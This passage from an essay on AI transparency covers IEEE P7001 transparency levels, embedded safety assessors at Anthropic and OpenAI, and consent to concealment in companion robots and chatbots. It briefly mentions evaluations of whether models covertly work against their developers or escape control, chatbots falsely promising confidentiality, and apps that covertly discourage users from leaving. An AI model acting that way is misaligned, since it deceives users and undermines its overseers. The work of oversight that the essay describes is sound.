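Another approach begins with a minimum that the company owes every user, whatever the product is for. The Principles of Robotics, for example, require a robot's machine nature to be transparent. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sets a more demanding standard. It calls for information that its audience can understand, that bears on what users see when they use the system, and that is honest, meaning true, as complete as necessary and free of any intent to deceive. A minimum like this protects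 the woman from a company whose goals conflict with hers.

A rule that has to fit every product will leave out a lot, though, and companies may do no more than it requires. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a maker could satisfy the Principles by putting technical documentation on a website, which an elderly user would then have to find, read and understand. A minimum for users can also overlook the loan applicant, who never uses the bank's system.

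The third approach scales duties to risk, as the EU does with its rules for high-risk systems. This saves effort, since a program that recommends songs doesn't need detailed event logs. But someone has to estimate the risk in advance, and the company often holds most of the evidence. Companions are especially hard to classify, because a regulator who looked only at the near-zero average effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues might rate them low-risk and miss the people who become dependent.

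The fourth approach is to specify levels of transparency that an assessor can test for. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of a standard that does this, written for the engineers' association IEEE. It has separate scales for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and the assessor only has to decide whether the feature that a level requires is present. In shortened form, two of the scales for robots are:

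| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records what happened around the robot |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
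| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Winfield and colleagues try the scales on two imaginary products. One, RoboTED, is a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot in the cloud. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. The other is a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. Its maker aims for level 3 for accident investigators and explains that the robot doesn't need levels 4 and 5 because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Requiring designers to justify where they stop is one of the method's best features, because others can then question the decision to leave something out.

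RoboTED also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the levels record only whether a feature exists. A risk assessment of the bear warned that a child might come to believe it cares for them. Announcing that it is a robot does little to prevent this but still earns the level. To learn whether the feature works, a designer would have to watch people use it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people over-confident. Their scales also have no separate category for people like the refused loan applicant, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that calling a system "compliant" without giving its levels would be misleading.

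IEEE (2022) published the finished standard and made it free to read. According to IEEE's introduction, the standard's general principle is that it should always be possible to understand how and why a system behaved as it did, but nobody can currently promise this for a large language model.

A designer can combine the four approaches because they have different weaknesses. The minimum lists facts that no product goal can justify hiding, and each audience's goals determine what else to show it. Risk determines how much evidence the company needs that people understand the display, and how closely outsiders should check. Levels then let an assessor verify the resulting promises.

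### Between secrecy and full display

A company can choose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as giving details only when someone asks. Theodorou and colleagues think a user should be able to request an accurate account of a robot's abilities, goals, progress, sensor readings, reliability and errors. This approach suits companions, because constantly showing how one works might spoil a conversation. But it fails when people don't know there is anything to ask about.

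A rough calculation can help a designer decide which facts to show unasked. Suppose a fact would change what a share p of users do and save each of them a loss L, but a share r of those people would have asked anyway. Showing it costs every user c in time and attention. It is worth showing to everyone if

p × (1 − r) × L > c.

Suppose 10% of a companion's users would confide less if they knew that employees could read their conversations, and each would thereby avoid a harm they value at £20. If one in ten of those users would have asked anyway, telling everyone is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × £20 = £1.80 per user, far more than the cost of reading a sentence. A chart of activations might matter to one user in a thousand, half of whom would ask for it. At the same £20, displaying it is worth only a penny per user, so the company should leave it out of view. These figures are invented. In a real calculation,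 a company should not include revenue it would lose by being honest in the cost, c, and it should consider rare but severe harms separately.

Users could also control the amount of detail, as long as the control never hides the facts in the minimum. Wortham, in *What's that robot thinking?*, would like people to be able to adjust the detail of a robot's explanations according to how familiar they are with its tasks. Theodorou and colleagues also suggest preset levels, so that one person sees a robot's general drives while another follows each action. But people who have turned the detail down because they know a system well may not notice when an update changes it, so a designer could turn the detail back up for a while after each update.

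Summaries save people from reading raw records. For example, a progress bar can replace a list of everything a robot is doing. But any summary adds interpretation, and the people drafting the IEEE standard disagreed about whether that was desirable, because it might introduce errors or bias. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the raw record so that an auditor can check the summary against it.

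Some information is harmful or useless now but valuable later. A hospital can explain a triage decision to a patient after the emergency, and a bank can publish a fraud rule after replacing it. A company that delays disclosure should set in advance the date or event that ends the delay. Otherwise it can keep postponing until the product is off the market and people have lost interest.

### Outside assessors

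A company can also show sensitive information only to people who have agreed to protect it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So in October, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee.

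A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and also expects to test the company's monitors. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The agreements also include disclosure periods, so OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay publication.

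The published terms of three of these arrangements differ in important details, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) help show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for four months | A few models, raw chains of thought and selected tests, for six weeks |
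| What the company can redact | Material in categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, on request, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| Other terms on publishing | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
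| What the assessor may say about the limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depend on it | How redactions or a refusal to confirm something affect its conclusions | What access it asked for and got, and how this affected its conclusions |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts are most likely to disagree, but they know which points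 these are.

Anthropic decides for itself what it may redact, whereas the EU's Court of Justice would not let Dun & Bradstreet judge its own trade-secret claims. OpenAI's terms come closer to outside review. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the organisation being assessed.

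Critics say that OpenAI promised more than this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators "employee-like access", and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argues that assessors need to talk to staff to learn what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to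 start it, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

The dispute grew in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI narrowed the project so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on being allowed to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

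Assessors can also be too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on this last point, because a bank can't revoke its regulator's authority. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

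These assessments mostly concern whether models might escape their developers' control. Transluce's review covers tests for manipulation but won't measure what happens to users. An auditor of a companion app would need different records, but the disputes at the larger companies suggest what terms to ask for. She should choose her own questions, keep her access until the work is finished, send disputes over redaction to someone outside the company, and publish a list of what she requested but didn't get.

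### Five cases

The table applies this combination of approaches to five systems. "User" means the person operating or talking to the system, and "affected person" means anyone else it makes a difference to.

| System | User | Affected person | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Loan officer: the score, its main reasons and where it tends to be wrong | Applicant: the data used, the main reasons, realistic ways to improve and how to object | The full model, its data, fraud signals and results for different groups | Which kinds of facts count, error rates, and how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose |
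| Hospital triage model | Nurse: the urgency rating, the key readings behind it and any warning that the case is unusual | Patient: that a model helped set the priority, and how to ask for a new check; reasons afterwards | Logs, overrides, and what happened to patients | Results of trials, and who is responsible for mistakes |
| Companion app for adults | That it is a machine, who can read the chats, what its training rewards, and what a sale would mean; workings on request | People the user writes about: the policy on such information, but never the chats | Instructions, training rewards, experiments on farewells, and records of who opened chats | How the app makes money, and the audit's findings |
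| Care-home companion robot | Patient: what it reports, to whom and when. Staff: alerts, and what the robot can miss | Visitors and room-mates: when it records them and how to stop it | What it sensed, what it sent to staff and who looked | What such robots record, and how well they detect problems |
| General chatbot | The same minimum as the companion app; also sources and confidence for work, and what it remembers between uses | People whose case it helps to decide: its role, and how to object | Raw chains of thought, personality settings, and results for each kind of use | Safety tests, training aims, and how many people use it for comfort |

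Timing matters most for the triage model. A nurse with a full waiting room has time to use two or three readings but not a page of reasons. A patient whose pain is getting worse needs a quick way to report it more than a chart. The credit applicant has weeks to act on what she learns, so the bank can give her more detail.

The companion app also collects information about the people its users discuss. Suppose the woman has written for months about her husband. He has some claim to know what the company holds about him, but showing him would betray her confidence. The company should instead keep as little about him as possible and use that information only in her conversations with the app.

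### A robot with two jobs

The care-home robot is a harder case because its two jobs, companionship and monitoring, conflict. Suppose it sits with a patient in the evenings, talks about football, and tells the nurses if he falls, sleeps badly or mentions that he has stopped taking his tablets. A nurse could argue for keeping the reports secret from him, because if he knew about them he might stop confiding in the robot and a treatable problem would go unnoticed.

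Much of the monitoring works nearly as well without secrecy. He can't easily hide a fall from a robot in the room, even if he knows it reports falls. Secrecy makes the most difference to what he chooses to say, which is also where his claim to privacy is strongest. The home can therefore be open about the sensors without losing much, and the main dispute is over the conversations.

Even there, the advantage of secrecy depends on how long it lasts. Suppose patients who know about the reports mention six useful things a month to the robot, and patients who don't know mention ten. If the secret comes out after t months, patients feel betrayed and the number falls to two. Over two years, the open robot produces 6 × 24 = 144 useful reports and the secretive one produces

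10t + 2 × (24 − t) = 8t + 48.

The totals are equal at twelve months, so the secretive robot produces more useful reports only if no staff member, relative or patient exposes it for more than a year. These numbers are made up too, and different ones could favour secrecy. But the totals include only useful reports, so even a large surplus would not account for his right to decide who hears what he says.

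Winfield and colleagues want a care robot to answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" and "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" A truthful answer to either would reveal that the robot reports these events, so an honest robot can monitor patients covertly only if nobody asks. The designer also has to make sure the answers are true, since Character.AI's chatbots have falsely promised confidentiality. The robot could take its answer from the same list of rules that triggers its reports, so that a change to the rules would also change the answer.

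The robot's answer should also depend on who asks. If a visitor asks why it called a nurse, a full answer might reveal the patient's illness, so the robot should give that answer only to the patient and to staff who need it. Winfield and colleagues notice the same problem with RoboTED, whose explanations could disclose personal information about a child.

Logs raise a similar problem. The imaginary cleaning robot can keep a detailed record for accident investigators because its maker has promised to leave out personal data, but a companion's record will contain his conversations. The home could store it on the robot, erase it after a week or two, and let investigators open it only after an accident.

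The nurses also need to know the robot's limits. Theodorou and colleagues describe a risk that patients will trust a health-care robot too much and keep relying on it after it has malfunctioned. Staff could make the same mistake. If the robot reports that the patient is well, a busy nurse may visit him less often, so the robot's display should show her when a sensor has failed and which problems the robot can't detect.

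Some patients won't remember what the home told them. Wortham worries that vulnerable people, such as those with dementia, may come to believe that a robot is an animal or a person, but also thinks companion robots have improved patients' quality of life. A form signed on admission is of little use to such patients. A light that comes on whenever the robot is listening, and a short spoken reminder before it passes something on, would tell them what it is doing when they need to know. The home could also fit a fall sensor to the wall and let the robot keep patients company without reporting on them at all. The home would miss anything they might have revealed in conversation, but they would no longer need to wonder whether the robot was serving them or the home.

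### A chatbot for work and comfort

A general chatbot can be both a tool and a companion on the same day. Suppose a woman uses it at the office to check a budget and at home to talk about her marriage. Sources and a confidence score help her catch mistakes in the budget, but a confidence score beside a sympathetic sentence about her marriage would be absurd.

The user could choose between a work setting and a personal one, but many conversations involve both. If she asks for help with a letter to a divorce lawyer, she needs accurate information and may also be upset. The chatbot could try to detect what she wants, but that means estimating her emotional state, and people can be uncomfortable when a system infers things they didn't expect it to. A designer who uses such estimates should tell her and let her switch them off.

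Changing the setting should change only how much appears on the screen. The minimum facts must be the same in both settings, because records from one can carry over to the other. A chatbot that remembers what a user told it at night about her debts might give her more cautious advice about a budget the next morning. If her employer pays for the account, it may be able to read both conversations. She should be able to see what carries over between the two uses, and the designer should keep their records separate unless she chooses to join them.

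Training that makes a chatbot more agreeable to a user in the evening may also make it less likely to tell her at work that her budget is wrong. A control that reduces its warmth for work tasks could help, provided the designer explains to her what it does and someone has tested whether it works. An auditor should test each use separately, since good results on office tasks are weak evidence of how the chatbot affects a lonely person.

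Rules based on a product's label work badly for such a system. New York's law exempts systems marketed mainly as work tools, although many people turn to general-purpose assistants for comfort. It would be better to base duties on how people use the product, which the developer can estimate from aggregate data without letting employees read private chats. The IEEE levels could also apply separately to each use, so that a good manual for office work would not raise the system's score as a companion.

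### Can people agree to what they don't know?

This scheme still lets companies hide some things from users, including anything shown only to an auditor. The obvious objection is that users can't consent to concealment they don't know about. If the patient doesn't know that the robot reports his conversations, he hasn't agreed to it, however good the nurses' reasons are.

One reply is that people can agree in advance to have something concealed from them. A participant in a blinded drug trial consents to not knowing whether she is taking the drug or a placebo. She knows that the researchers are keeping a secret, why they are keeping it and what the possible answers are. She also knows that someone else has the answer and can reveal it in an emergency. Someone who asks a companion to run a murder mystery similarly agrees not to be told who did it.

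The reply works when people know about the arrangement and only a detail is secret, such as the exact threshold in a fraud rule or the contents of an audit file whose purpose the company has explained. It doesn't work when the secret is what sort of arrangement they have entered. "This robot may keep things from you for your own good" is so vague that it would permit almost anything, while "This robot tells a nurse if you mention skipping your tablets" is clear enough to consent to but gives the secret away. The home could tell him that the robot sometimes passes on what he says, without telling him each time it does. He can then agree, but the monitoring is no longer covert, and he may confide less. The home has to accept that loss, because his agreement is worth having only if he can hold something back.

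The same test rules out secret tactics for keeping users in an app. A company can't claim that the woman would have agreed to let its companion sometimes discourage her from leaving, in undisclosed ways, if it would be unwilling to ask her for that agreement on the sign-up page.

Even a clear sentence may not produce real consent. Mei and colleagues describe two ways standard privacy notices fail. Some people accept a policy because they have no alternative, and others wrongly believe that being offered a choice has put them in control. To avoid the first problem, a care home has to offer the patient the same care if he refuses. It could check for the second by asking him, a day later, who hears what he tells the robot. His agreement also can't cover his room-mate, who needs a way to stop the robot from recording him.

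Advance consent is weakest when the person changes. A patient might agree to the reports while he is well, then develop dementia and be distressed to find the robot listening. His earlier decision deserves some weight, especially if he foresaw this situation. But he made it to protect himself, and the listening now distresses him. If he keeps sending the robot away, the staff should stop the recordings and look for another way to keep him safe.
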